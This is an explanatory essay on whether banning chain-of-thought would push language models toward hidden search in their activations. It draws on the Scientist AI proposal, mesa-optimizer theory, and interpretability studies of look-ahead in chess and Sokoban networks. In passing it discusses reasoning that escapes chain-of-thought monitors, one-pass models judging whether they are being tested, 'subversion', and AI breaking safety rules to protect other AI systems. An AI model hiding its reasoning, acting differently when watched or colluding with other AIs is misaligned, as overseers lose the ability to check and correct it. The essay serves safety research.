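# Does forbidding chain-of-thought push an AI system to search inside its own activations?

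## What would a ban on chain-of-thought forbid, and what is it for?

Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes as text and then reads back as input before it answers. Developers train many current models to work this way because it helps on hard problems. A designer who wants a system that only predicts, and never pursues goals of its own, might still forbid it, because a model's own text can steer what the model does next. The objection is that training under such a ban could reward a network for doing the same reasoning out of sight, in the numbers that pass between its layers, and so produce the goal-pursuing system the designer hoped to avoid. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what the ban covers, since both strict and loose rules could be described as a ban on chain-of-thought.

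### How a written step re-enters the network

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the lists, using what the layer below computed for the same token and the tokens before it. After the top layer, the network uses the last token's list to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A simple program then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass. The numbers passed between layers are called hidden activations, and people cannot read them directly.

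Each token a model writes is added to its input, so the model conditions its later output on its earlier output. This is called self-conditioning. It happens whenever a model writes more than one token, and chain-of-thought relies on it.

Suppose a model is asked how many bags a shop fills if it has 23 boxes of 4 pens, sells 17 pens and packs the rest into bags of 5. The steps are 23 × 4 = 92, then 92 − 17 = 75, then 75 ÷ 5 = 15. If the model has to answer at once, and "15" is a single token, the whole calculation has to fit into one forward pass. Perhaps some lower layers arrive at 92, which exists only as a pattern in the activations. Layers above them then have to subtract 17, and layers higher still have to divide by 5. If the stack ends before the division, the model can only guess, though a network trained on many such sums may have learned a shortcut that skips the steps. With chain-of-thought,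 the model writes out "23 × 4 = 92", and 92 becomes part of the input. The next pass can then use the full stack of layers for the subtraction.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written text as working memory for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Activations in a transformer travel only from lower layers to upper ones. What an upper layer computes at one token can reach the upper layers at later tokens, but it can reach the lower layers only through a token that the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues see a safety opportunity in this, because a person or a program can read the text and catch a plan to misbehave. A ban gives up that opportunity, so it needs a good reason.

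### The Scientist AI proposal

The reason for a ban comes from the idea of a non-agentic predictor, a system built to give probabilities for statements or events, without goals it acts to achieve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes one called Scientist AI, and the organisation LawZero is now developing the design.

The proposal has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine takes a question X, with its context, and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. Ideally that probability is an average over all the theories T, each weighted by its standing in the light of the data D:

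P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D), summed over T.

The weight P(T | D) is proportional to the theory's prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. The prior halves with every extra bit in the theory's description, so short theories start with a large advantage. Nobody can compute the full sum, but a neural network learns to approximate the result.

Bengio and colleagues say that agency requires intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. To make this predictor non-agentic, they want to keep its intelligence, limit its affordances to outputting a probability, and give it no goals. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. An ordinary classifier that learns to assign accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its designer arbitrarily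 gave one class double weight. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the predictor on a fixed body of data, with no reward for anything that happens in the world after it answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the predictor is not trained to act or to play a part in a conversation.

One intended use of the predictor is as a guardrail. When an AI agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance that the action will do harm, and the surrounding software blocks it if the estimate is too high. A guardrail with its own goals for the outcome would be worse than having none, which is why the designers are so concerned that the predictor could acquire goals without anyone noticing.

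### How a goal could come in through the text

A model that learns from human writing learns to continue a text as its writer would have, and human writers have goals. Bengio and colleagues point out that a prompt tends to evoke a particular kind of person, whose goals can shape the output even if the prompt never mentions them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI*, a plain-language overview from LawZero, that a model of the distribution of human text has no goals as a predictor. But sampling sequences of words from it, they add, often yields agentic behaviour by imitation, because people are agents.

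Suppose someone asks a predictor of this kind how likely a regulator is to approve a reactor by June, and lets it reason in writing first. By chance, the early sentences read as if the project's chief engineer wrote them, and the engineer dreads a delay. Every later forward pass has those sentences in its input, and the most likely continuation of the engineer's argument is more of the same argument. The final estimate may be the one the engineer would give the regulator, which may not be the best one. A random turn in the text can therefore introduce a character with a goal, even though nobody gave the system one.

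Written reasoning can also preserve a goal from one step to the next. Bengio and colleagues hold that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of the goal. A plain transformer that answers with one token carries nothing over to a further step. If a model writes a page of reasoning, however, an aim it states in the second line is still there to read in the fortieth. They also note that a user could turn their system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. Chain-of-thought creates a smaller loop of the same kind within a single answer.

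This worry comes from first principles, and the support for it is modest. *AI Safety* (2026), which outlines Scientist AI as one layer in a larger safety architecture, only suggests that imitated human drives could explain some misbehaviour in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. A ban on written reasoning also wouldn't keep out every character, because a user's prompt can call up the engineer just as well, and the model then answers as him from the first token. A model that replies in full sentences also keeps reading its own output, whether or not those sentences count as reasoning. The ban works cleanly only if the answer is a single token or a probability taken straight from the network.

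### Three versions of the ban

The mildest rule is a **use-only ban**, which lets developers train the model on written reasoning but requires it to answer without any once it is in service. Korbak and colleagues recommend a similar restriction as a test, though not as a way to build a safer predictor. Evaluators would measure how well a model reasons when it cannot write, for instance in a single forward pass, to learn how much reasoning can escape a monitor. Scientist AI has a mode that would satisfy the ban. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) let the predictor return its estimate directly, which they call "system 1" after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thought. The other option in their design uses written statements.

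A **training ban** forbids written steps during training as well as during use, so every adjustment to the network favours whatever gives good answers without them. The objection about hidden search applies mainly to this kind of ban, because a use-only ban leaves in place a network that could rely on written steps during training.

A **full ban** also excludes recurrence in the activations, where the network feeds hidden activations back into its own layers, either from one token to the next or by running the same layers several times within one forward pass (recurrent depth). Without this clause, a developer could recover the lost written steps by looping the activations, where nobody can read them. Korbak and colleagues warn that models with such architectures might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. An older argument also supports the clause. In *Risks from Learned Optimization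 in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that a network which can store and recall intermediate results has more time to finish a computation, which makes it easier for training to produce a network that runs an optimization process of its own. They treat recurrence as a risk factor but do not call for a ban on it.

In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues forbid the system to carry memory from one query to the next, so that a fresh instance handles each query and the same question always gets the same result. This rule is much narrower than its section heading, "No persistent internal or external recurrence", suggests. They allow a recurrent mechanism for reading a long input as long as it restarts with every query. The 2026 paper uses "stateless" in the same sense, and neither rule restricts reasoning within a query.

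Bengio and colleagues are enthusiastic about that kind of reasoning and did not propose a ban on it. They wrote in 2025 that a neural network's immediate answer is often incoherent, prone to bias and open to manipulation. They proposed giving the system extra time, when it is used, to generate explanations, arguments and proofs, and compared this to chain-of-thought and to the tree search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Bengio described the predictor as a neural net with extra apparatus around it, "like chain-of-thought style".

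The 2026 paper turns the apparatus into a component called the Explainer. Given a query, the Explainer generates a few statements that might be relevant. The predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, and the final answer averages over several such sets. If the query is whether a mathematical conjecture holds, the statements might form a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence than a direct guess. Bengio and colleagues use the Explainer both during and after training, so their design would violate a ban on chain-of-thought in training as well as one that covers only use.

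Fornasiere and colleagues still have an answer to the chief engineer, which is to change the kind of text the system reads. Before training, they would convert ordinary sources into records of who said what, so that "the delay will ruin us" becomes "the engineer wrote that the delay would ruin them". The Explainer's statements are claims about the world, which the predictor can score as true or false. The system still conditions on its own output, since the final probability depends on statements it produced, but the text fed back into it should be a list of claims rather than a half-finished speech. They would even let the part that generates arguments occasionally be misleading or self-serving, provided that the part that estimates probabilities stays neutral and checks the arguments. The proposal depends heavily on converting the training data, but the 2026 paper lists only the requirements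 for that conversion and does not give an algorithm.

### Internal search and the mesa-optimizer

The pen problem takes a fixed sequence of operations and requires no choices. In chess, a player has to choose a move by considering several, working out the likely replies and comparing the results. A language model could write out these steps, move by move. In internal search, the network does the same kind of thing within its hidden activations, generating candidate answers or plans, comparing them and selecting one.

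Hubinger and colleagues use a related and somewhat stricter notion. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. A system can produce good results without being an optimizer, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in the bottle, because the cap's designer did the searching. Training a neural network is an optimization process, since it searches for good settings of the network's parameters. When training produces a network that also optimizes, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

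A mesa-optimizer is a safety problem because its objective may differ from the one it was trained on. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a system trained to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The system may learn the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and the two give identical results in training but different results in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Internal search need not involve a mismatched objective. A network could search briefly for the likeliest cause of a strange measurement and have no further objective, and Bengio and colleagues expect training to disfavor a hidden agenda because of the overhead it adds.

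Predicting people's behaviour is a harder case. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might require a process similar to human judgment inside the model, including motives, and that a system able to reason about optimization could reuse the same machinery to optimize. A ban on chain-of-thought would stop the model from writing out the chief engineer's monologue. But the model would still have to work out what the engineer will do next, and under a full ban it would have to do so in a single pass through its hidden activations.

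## Why might the ban reward search inside the network?

According to the objection, training under a ban would make the hidden work of a single pass more elaborate, and on some questions it would amount to search. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some questions need search to answer well.
2. Training lowers a network's error by any route open to it.
3. The ban closes the written route.
4. So the remaining reward goes to computation in the hidden activations.

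The conclusion is only about computation, which is a weaker claim than one about search, so a critic of the ban still has to show that it rewards search in particular. The premises also hold less generally than they first appear to.

### How far the premises hold

Search matters when the answer depends on comparing many possibilities, such as whether White can force mate or whether a conjecture has a short proof. Many useful questions don't require it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) discusses Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for every possible answer in one pass, much as a predictor under the ban would. Jev is meant for tasks such as classification, routing and guardrails, where one pass should be enough and written steps would only add computation. But a guardrail that has to judge a long plan may need to look ahead, because the harm may come several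 steps after an innocent-looking first one.

The premise about training is nearly accurate. The training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. It then shifts the parameters in the directions that reduce the error, without favouring reasoning that people can read.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) offer some direct evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle, let it reason in writing and rewarded only the final answer. To see whether the reasoning mattered, they cut it short at successive points and made the model answer immediately. On 18 of the 40 tasks, the cuts made little difference by the end of training. The model had improved on those tasks mostly without using its written reasoning, even though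 it was free to use it.

Yu and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that forced the model to answer directly. On tasks where the written reasoning had little effect on the answer and didn't give another model enough information to recover it, direct answering did about as well, scoring 0.053 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned in writing scored 0.18 higher. A ban would therefore have changed little on the first group, where training already relied on internal computation, but on the second it would have removed a benefit that internal computation did not replace.

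But reward training does not find every route open to a model. On eight tasks where the model had ignored its own reasoning, Yu and colleagues first showed it worked solutions from a stronger model and then ran the same reward training. With enough examples, the model came to rely on its written steps, and its accuracy finished at roughly 0.5 to 0.63 instead of about 0.3. Reward alone had not led the model to this better written route, even though it was available all along. Training finds the routes it can reach by small improvements, and this limit should apply to hidden search as well.

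The three versions of the ban differ mainly in whether they block written reasoning during training. A use-only ban doesn't, so it changes no gradient and creates no new pressure to search internally. It does reduce accuracy. When He and colleagues replaced the finished written reasoning of four reasoning models with meaningless filler before they answered, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. A developer could reintroduce some pressure by training several models and keeping whichever answers best without writing, but that pressure would be much weaker than the pressure from millions of gradient steps.

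A training ban that covers everything a model writes stops it from reasoning in writing. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a ban that covered only the section set aside for reasoning. They gave Qwen3 models prompts in which that section was empty and already closed, and trained them with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American school competition, rose from 17% to 43%. Its visible answers grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and expressions like "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common.

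The model had moved its reasoning into the answer. Zhu and colleagues checked this by finding a small part of the activations that distinguishes the thinking mode from the non-thinking mode. When they reset that part to its values from before the training, 75% of the improvement disappeared. Even without such training, the same 8-billion-parameter model writes long answers with thinking switched off, averaging 4,062 tokens per AIME problem (*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, 2025). The objection therefore fully applies only when the answer is too short to hold any reasoning, such as a single token or a probability.

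Under a training ban, reward can also go to search that uses loops in the activations, if the network has any. A full ban rules out those loops too, so reward can only go to search within a single pass through a fixed stack of layers, where there is the least room for it.

### When training favours a network that searches

The move from "computation" to "search" needs a reason why searching would beat other ways of getting the answer. Hubinger and colleagues give one, using a simple model of where the work gets done. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of options, so choosing one plan from 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do this work in advance by tuning heuristics, which is a form of amortization. Or it can produce a network that does its own selecting when a question arrives. They write the best balance as

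x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ].

Here P is the total optimization power of the training run, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The network applies x bits of search to each question, and f(x) is the optimization power needed to train a network that can do this. N is the number of kinds of question, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training divides the remaining P − f(x) among all N kinds, but the network searches afresh on every question, so each question gets the full x bits.

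Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f, but if, for example, P is 10,000 bits and f(x) is 100x², the expression is largest when x = N/200.

| Kinds of question (N) | Bits per question from tuning alone | Best amount of search (x*) | Bits per question with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Search is barely worth having with 100 kinds of question, but with 2,000, training does best by putting everything into it. A predictor that has to answer questions about anything from reactor permits to number theory belongs near the bottom of the table, so internal search is a problem for its designers whether or not they ban chain-of-thought.

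The formula doesn't distinguish between written and hidden search. It also puts no limit on x, although Hubinger and colleagues note that the network's computing power must set one. A ban lowers that limit. Suppose that one pass can hold only 3 bits of search. With 2,000 kinds of question, training would then use 900 bits for search and spread the other 9,100 across the kinds of question as tuning, for a total of 7.55 bits per question. This network searches much less and relies much more on heuristics than a model that could write out its search, but all of its search is hidden.

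Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Real questions overlap, so tuning for one kind often helps with another, which makes the effective N smaller than the number of topics. I trust the model on the direction of diversity's effect, but on very little else.

### Other conditions for a mesa-optimizer

Besides diversity, Hubinger and colleagues discuss compression as a condition. If a maze is long enough, a list of every turn is longer than a short program that can solve any maze. A training process that favors simple networks might therefore produce the general program even when trained on only one maze. This pressure might be stronger on a small network that has to do without written steps, since it has to get more performance out of the same number of parameters.

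Limits on running time, by contrast, discourage search. A search takes time whenever the network runs, so a penalty on time favours heuristics that training has prepared in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a given problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Their paper supports a ban on chain-of-thought in two ways, because the ban works like a harsh time limit and also removes a store of intermediate results, the feature that makes recurrence a risk factor in their account.

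Training may have more difficulty producing search in the activations than in text, even where it would help. Training moves by small steps and keeps what helps, but a search procedure may be useless until most of it is in place. For example, a component that scores chess moves achieves little if nothing else proposes moves or compares the scores. A model can start learning to search in text by imitating people who show their working, but it has no such examples for search in its activations.

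Their remark about hard-coded search is the best support for the objection. If programmers supply the search procedure and the network only supplies judgements for it to use, the network gains less from learning to search for itself. Their example is Go and chess programs, in which programmers wrote the tree search that explores moves. If the programmers removed the tree search and kept training the network to win, the network would again gain more from searching internally.

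In ordinary chain-of-thought, the model has learned how to explore and when to stop, so its search is not hard-coded in this sense. A model that searches in its own text may therefore already be a mesa-optimizer, though one whose work people can read. The Explainer in the Scientist AI design comes closer to hard-coded search, because programmers fix the procedure that scores and averages its statements. A ban on free-form reasoning alone would keep that work outside the network, but a ban strict enough to remove the Explainer would leave the network to do it internally.

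Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues write mostly about reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it does. A reader of the forum version of their paper pointed out that a pure predictor, which never acts, could also become a mesa-optimizer if its training data were diverse enough. The paper's formula supports this, because it doesn't depend on whether the network outputs actions or probabilities.

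### What pretraining already rewards

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of text, making each prediction in one pass through the network. Whenever the text gives a result without the steps leading to it, the network can lower its error by working out the result internally. Pretraining therefore creates pressure towards hidden computation even without a ban, and a defender of the ban can reasonably ask what the ban adds to that pressure.

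One-pass ability has grown a lot even in models trained without a ban. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. They estimated how long a person would need for the questions that each model got right half the time. For GPT-5.5, the figure is about three minutes. Across models, the figure has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the questions test recall, and the human times for some benchmarks were estimated by an AI model, so the three minutes are only a rough guide.

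The ban also has no effect on pretraining on text by other people, because the network's own reasoning is never part of the input. It only makes a difference in training where the model could have used its own written steps to get a better score. That means the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining for a typical chatbot, and training with the Explainer for Scientist AI.

This later training matters a great deal for capability. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with an earlier measurement on software tasks, where models could reason in writing. The length of task those models could manage doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. A ban during training would remove all the reward for written reasoning. The model might earn some of that reward through hidden computation instead, and it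 might lose some, as Yu and colleagues' model lost 0.18 by answering directly.

A designer could add more pressure by changing the training data. In a textbook, the answer to the pen problem usually comes after the steps, so the network gains little by computing 15 from the question alone. If the designer removes the steps and trains on only the questions and answers, the network has to do the whole calculation in one pass. This goes beyond a ban on the model's own writing, but someone determined to keep reasoning out of the text might well do it.

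### Do written and hidden reasoning compete?

The pretraining reply doesn't settle whether the ban increases hidden search or leaves it unchanged. Extending the formula shows what the answer depends on. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of question and 10,000 bits of training, and search is split into a written part w, which takes 100w² bits of training, and a hidden part h, which takes 400h². If the two parts simply add up, the best amounts are 5 bits of written search and 1.25 bits of hidden search. A ban removes the written part, but the best amount of hidden search is still 1.25 bits.

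The ban increases hidden search only if written and hidden search are substitutes. Suppose searching can gain at most 4 bits on a question. When writing is allowed, the best split is 3.2 bits from written search and 0.8 from hidden search. Under the ban, the best amount of hidden search rises to 1.25 bits. But if the two are complements, and practice at writing makes hidden search half as difficult, the ban reduces hidden search.

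| Relation between written and hidden search | Hidden search with writing allowed | Hidden search under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.25 bits | 1.25 bits |
| Substitutes | 0.8 bits | 1.25 bits |
| Complements | 2.5 bits | 1.25 bits |

These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on their exact values. The objection holds only if written and hidden reasoning are substitutes, at least on the questions where search matters.

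Written reasoning and search inside the network are probably partly complements. A forward pass produces each token of a written chain, so training that rewards good chains also improves the passes that write them. For example, the model has to compute 92 internally before it can write "23 × 4 = 92", and it has to detect within one pass that the current case isn't leading to a solution before it can write "try the other case".

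*Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) tested networks on questions that take two steps to answer. For familiar kinds of question, the intermediate result was readable at layer 3 in a network trained on written steps, but only at layer 5 in one trained without them. An earlier intermediate result leaves more layers for the second step, so training on written steps may have made the network better at reasoning without them. The two modes also seem to share mechanisms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adding a suitable vector to a model's activations can make it reason step by step without being prompted to.

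The trend that Ward and colleagues measured is harder to interpret. One-pass ability did not obviously stall once developers began training heavily on written reasoning, which is weak evidence against the idea that written practice strongly displaces hidden reasoning. But models also grew and their data improved over the same years, and the plausible range for the doubling time, 167 to 691 days, is wide enough to hide a substantial change in either direction.

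I think written and internal reasoning are complements while a model is learning basic steps, and become substitutes once it can do a step either way. If so, the effect of a ban would depend on when it starts. A model that never trains on its own written steps would miss that practice, while one that learns to write them before the ban would keep the benefit of the practice and have a new reason to use it internally. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, remove the written steps gradually during further training, so success with their method is little evidence about a ban that applies from the start.

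### Shortcuts instead of search

Even where the ban increases hidden computation, that computation may not be search. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers were trained to work out the combined effect of up to 128 operations, each from a set of 60, without writing anything down. For one such set, a network with a fixed number of layers can provably compute the exact answer, but the trained networks got only one in four answers right at the full length. A network would get the same accuracy by counting how often each operation appears, ignoring the order, and guessing among the four results still possible.

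Training would have rewarded the exact method, but the model learned to count instead. This makes hidden optimizers somewhat less worrying, though it also means the model predicts less accurately than it could. Yu and colleagues saw something similar in puzzles about transforming grids of numbers, where the model improved by learning shortcuts that bypassed the step-by-step work. Neither task requires search, since the operations come in a fixed order and there is nothing to choose. The results therefore show that training can miss a good internal method, but not that it would miss search in particular.

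A critic of the ban can reply that shortcuts fail on unfamiliar questions, so a broad enough training set would keep penalizing them. I think that is right, and it is the role of N in the formula. But penalizing shortcuts doesn't guarantee that training will find search. If every small change towards search makes the predictions worse before it makes them better, training may keep the shortcut despite its errors.

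### How developers could bring the search back

A ban could also lead developers to change the network itself, which the argument so far has treated as fixed. A developer whose predictor does badly under a ban will want to recover the lost performance, and the obvious way is to use a network that can do more in one pass. On MATH-500, the models that He and colleagues tested solved between 13% and 33% of the problems without their written reasoning, and the largest model did best. Hubinger and colleagues expect greater capacity to make mesa-optimizers more likely, because training can then produce a wider range of algorithms, including ones that search.

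Extra layers are an inefficient way to do this. According to a blog post from Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, they add the same amount of computation to every input, however easy. A better option, according to the post, is to reuse one block of layers several times, which could let the model take more steps on harder questions. Researchers have already built language models with this design, called recurrent depth. A developer who had given up written steps would have a strong commercial reason to adopt it. A full ban rules it out but still allows a bigger network.

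A developer who loses half of a model's accuracy by switching off its written reasoning has good reason to make the next model better at answering without it. This incentive can undermine a use-only ban as well, because it doesn't depend on a gradient that favours hidden search. Ward and colleagues expect one-pass ability to reach about 25 minutes of human work by 2030 if the current trend continues. They think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term planning to gain power. They warn that 25 minutes would allow much more subversion.

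## Do networks that answer without writing steps learn to search?

Some networks learn to look ahead in their hidden activations. The clearest cases are networks that play chess or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and language models provide a weaker case. But search also requires comparing alternatives, and researchers have found much less evidence of that in networks with a fixed number of layers.

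### How to tell search from a rule of thumb

A good answer doesn't show how a network reached it. If a chess network recommends giving up a knight, it may have followed the line of play as far as checkmate, or it may have learned that a sacrifice usually works against a king hemmed in by its own pawns.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as choosing among several whole or partial plans by their predicted outcomes. A network could therefore have a plan without searching, for instance if a position triggers a route that worked in training.

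Researchers often start by training a small model, called a probe, to read some fact from the activations, such as the player's move after next. A successful probe may have computed the fact itself instead of reading it from the activations. As a control, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, or on the board position alone. The fact may also be present in the activations without affecting the output. To test this, researchers change some of the activations and check whether the network's choice changes accordingly.

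Another way to test for search is to give a network more computing time on the same position. A network that hasn't finished searching can use the time to continue, while one that applies a fixed rule of thumb gains nothing from it. The test requires a network that can run for longer on the same input, which a plain transformer answering in one forward pass can't do.

### Strong chess in a single pass

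In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues measured how well a transformer could play chess with no search program attached. They took positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches possible continuations, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained transformers to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. During play, a simple program ran the network on each legal move and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

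Like the predictor that a ban would produce, this network learned from a fixed body of data, received no reward for winning games, and returns probabilities in a single pass. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorization can't explain the result, since only 1.33% of the starting positions in the test puzzles appeared in the training data.

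Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament against AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same approach. Both normally combine a tree search with a policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move.

| System | Search program while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
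| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

On the puzzles, the transformer almost matches AlphaZero with search. But adding a search program to Leela's policy network raises its rating by more than 500 points, so whatever the network does in one pass is a poor substitute for the full search.

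Ruoss and colleagues tested how the transformer plays, but their main experiments didn't examine its activations. They suggest that a transformer might carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers. In smaller models with the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 55% with 2 layers to 81% with 16, then fell to 80% with 32. That fits a step-by-step search, but it also fits any other calculation that builds on earlier results, and amortization could explain strong play without any search.

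### Future moves inside Leela

Later in 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined a chess network's activations directly in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied a Leela policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, without its search program. The network chooses a move in one forward pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so the researchers could examine what the activations at a particular square contribute.

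Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where a rule of thumb would probably fail. From 900,000 puzzles, they removed those that a smaller version of Leela could solve and, of the rest, kept those that the full network solved, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook move to h4. They count each side's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, something about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

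They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle they made a slightly different board, such as by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the smaller network's, because such changes should mostly not affect a shallow rule. Then they ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activations at one square and one layer with those from the altered board.

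At layer 10, replacing the activations at the destination square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also replaced the activations at each of the other squares separately, except the first move's destination and the square they had altered. The most influential of these lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would take a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

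They also found a path that the information takes. A transformer moves information between tokens through units called attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often connected the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

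Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, such as a knight's L-shaped jump. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from using that move's destination. In 60% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to represent the future move and compute some of its consequences.

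A probe identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show that Leela's choice of move depends on this information. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. They also selected unusually difficult positions that Leela solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game.

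### Does Leela compare different lines?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the chess network Leela compares two lines of play. The test used 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of around one half. If Leela weighs the two lines against each other, damaging its information about one should make it more likely to choose the other. Replacing the activations at the destination square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one solution, but this is the best evidence that a network of fixed depth compares alternatives.

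Cruz also examined later moves in the best line. In most kinds of puzzle, interventions at the destination of the fifth move affected the choice of the first move. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit. A probe still did better on the trained network than on a random one, but its accuracy was low.

Leela's mechanism is more specialised than a general search program. The head in layer 12 responds most strongly when a piece moves to a square, the opponent captures it there, and the next move goes to a different square. The head responds to this pattern at the start of a line or a few moves later, and it matters more when checkmate is near. Other patterns rely on different heads or show little effect. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns, and a learned pattern that applies at several points in a line has features of both.

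Internal look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output stage to the activations at earlier layers to see which move the network would have chosen at each one. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles where an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate.

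The look-ahead mechanism still worked in the puzzles that Leela failed. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles that Leela solved, and interventions had similar but somewhat weaker effects. Sandmann and colleagues noticed that the last layers shifted towards safe moves. When they changed the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the failed puzzles. With the same change, it newly solved 519 puzzles in a broader set but failed 129 that it had solved before.

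A rule of thumb had therefore overridden a solution the network had already computed. This makes hidden search harder to judge, because a search mechanism may not control the output, and a network that gives a wrong answer may still have found the right one.

Leela also complicates the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that a network gains less from learning to search when programmers supply the search procedure. Leela's programmers used a tree search to play the training games and trained the policy network to predict which moves the search would favour. The network still learned to look ahead, presumably because looking ahead helps to predict the result of a search. This doesn't refute Hubinger and colleagues, who claimed only that the incentive would be weaker. But it suggests that an outside reasoning component, such as the Explainer in the Scientist AI design, might not stop the predictor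 from learning to look ahead.

### A Sokoban network that forms and revises plans

Better evidence for full search comes from a network that plays Sokoban, but that network has recurrence, which a plain transformer lacks. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes across a grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They trained a general-purpose network by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs them three times before each action, for nine layers of computation in sequence. It also carries hidden activations over from one action to the next. The network did better when it had extra time before its first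 move, and Guez and colleagues concluded that it was planning. Their evidence came from its performance, and what happened inside the network remained an open question for several years.

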